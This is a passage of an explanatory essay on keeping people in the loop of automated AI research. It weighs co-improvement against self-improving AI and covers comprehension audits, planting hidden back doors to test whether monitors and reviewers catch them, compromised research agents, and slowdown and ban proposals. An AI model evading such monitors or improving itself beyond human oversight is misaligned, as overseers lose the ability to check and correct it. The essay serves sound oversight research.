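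Clark himself supports preparing for this. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) compares proposals for overseeing automated AI R&D to a car's pedals and sensors, since they would make it easier to slow down or change course in a crisis. His doubt is therefore a good objection to relying on companies' goodwill, but a weaker objection to co-improvement as a policy goal.

### Clune's case for self-improving AI

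Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, works on the kind of AI that Weston and Foerster want to avoid. He recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company. He gives three reasons for his work in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He believes that superintelligence could cure diseases and create abundance, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He considers self-improving AI inevitable, so he wants people who care about safety to build it. He also thinks self-improvement can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have developed methods that automatically search for a model's unexpected abilities and failures so developers can understand and fix them.

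The benefits of superintelligence are not a reason to choose self-improvement over co-improvement, because Weston and Foerster expect both to lead to it. The argument that self-improving AI is inevitable is stronger, but it doesn't settle when that AI will arrive or how much people can control it. A new company might make development more careful, or it might add to the competition that pushes people out of the loop.

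Clune's point about automated safety work is the most direct challenge to co-improvement. A program can try far more attacks on a model than a team of people can, and requiring a person at each step would slow the search. But researchers could run such a search as part of co-improvement if they still decided which failures mattered and whether a repair had worked. The disagreement is then about how much of the process needs people. Clune does not want the process to go unchecked, and he co-wrote a paper with Chan and others that urges governments to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion.

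### Could co-improvement itself be dangerous?

Others object to where the process leads. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that building AI that improves itself autonomously is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He was not speaking about co-improvement, but his objection also applies if co-improvement produces the same kind of system. Weston and Foerster expect that it will, and they recommend it partly because they think it is faster. If they are right about the speed, co-improvement would give people less time to prepare for AI that can improve itself without them.

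Their answer is that safety research would also go faster. A simple calculation shows when that is enough. Suppose that without AI's help, developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in T years, and safety researchers would do T years of work in the meantime. If AI makes capability research c times as fast and safety research s times as fast, developers reach that level in T/c years, and the safety work done by then is

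(s / c) × T

With T = 10 and c = 2, safety researchers complete the equivalent of 7.5 years of work if s = 1.5, and 15 years if s = 3. Co-improvement therefore increases the amount of safety research done in time only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research.

Nobody has compared how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment made fast progress on a safety problem, but it had a reliable score, which many safety problems lack. OpenAI has pointed out that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, but it said in the same announcement that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", according to the Los Angeles Times.

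Some preparations would not go faster at all. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Passing laws also takes time.

Whether keeping researchers in the loop makes AI safer depends on what co-improvement replaces. If companies would otherwise build self-improving AI at the same speed or faster, it makes the outcome safer to the extent that researchers can notice problems and act on them. If the alternative is slower development, co-improvement could increase the danger even with attentive researchers at every step.

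### Making human involvement count

A person who approves work without understanding it adds little safety. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* observed in 2025 that the criteria for meaningful human approval were still unclear. It recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as they automate the process.

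*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether researchers understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would select important research and question the team behind it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. No single person would need to understand everything, as long as the team collectively did. If the team failed, the auditors could delay the affected work, and the team could appeal.

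Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing reviewers as well as authors. A company would plant flaws in its agents' work, such as a hidden back door in a code change, and count how many got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens of airport staff. Companies could also plant bad proposals among the major decisions reserved for people, to see whether people reject them. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more alert than usual, so the results would probably overstate somewhat how well they usually catch flaws.

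Governments would need information of this kind to tell whether people still have a real part in the research. In October 2026, RAND, an American research institute, published *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which proposes policies intended to work across a range of plausible paths for AI. The researchers found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But they also found no systematic reporting on how much of their research companies have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. Reporting on the source of ideas would be especially useful for judging co-improvement, because it would show whether researchers still do more than approve AI's ideas.

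Sarma and colleagues also treat research agents as a security risk. These agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly influence future systems. A researcher could be working with a compromised agent even if the company had trained it well.

Outside evaluators can look for problems that a company's own staff miss or have reasons to play down. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They would verify safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These promises are voluntary, and Anthropic can still redact some information under its terms with METR. Chan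 and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to accept embedded auditors, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees nuclear plants.

The commitment was one part of a wider call to slow down. In July, 1,224 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown in the letter, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei called for one in September, a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Altman and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Amodei's essay pointed to the "right path forward", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

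Amodei wants companies to keep training models but to take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. He then wants companies to coordinate, first in democratic countries and later worldwide. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that he also raised the possibility of a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A slower pace would help reviewers keep up with agents, and if the limit applied to every company, none would fall behind its competitors by waiting for reviewers. But regulators would have to measure the speed, and METR could do so only roughly at Anthropic after eleven weeks inside the company. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* adds that competition authorities might not allow rivals to coordinate their pace.

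Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a more conditional approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute. Governments would define in advance when automated AI R&D becomes severely risky. A company that crossed that threshold would face incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours.

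Some politicians want a ban instead. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). President Trump opposes binding AI regulation and could veto either measure. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override, at least 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

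Lawmakers would also have to define recursive self-improvement. If a ban covered only AI that improves AI without people, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step, even if the employee understood little of the work. A ban on every use of AI to build better AI would outlaw co-improvement and the coding agents AI companies already use. A ban that allowed co-improvement would need a test of whether the people in the loop understand the work and can stop it.
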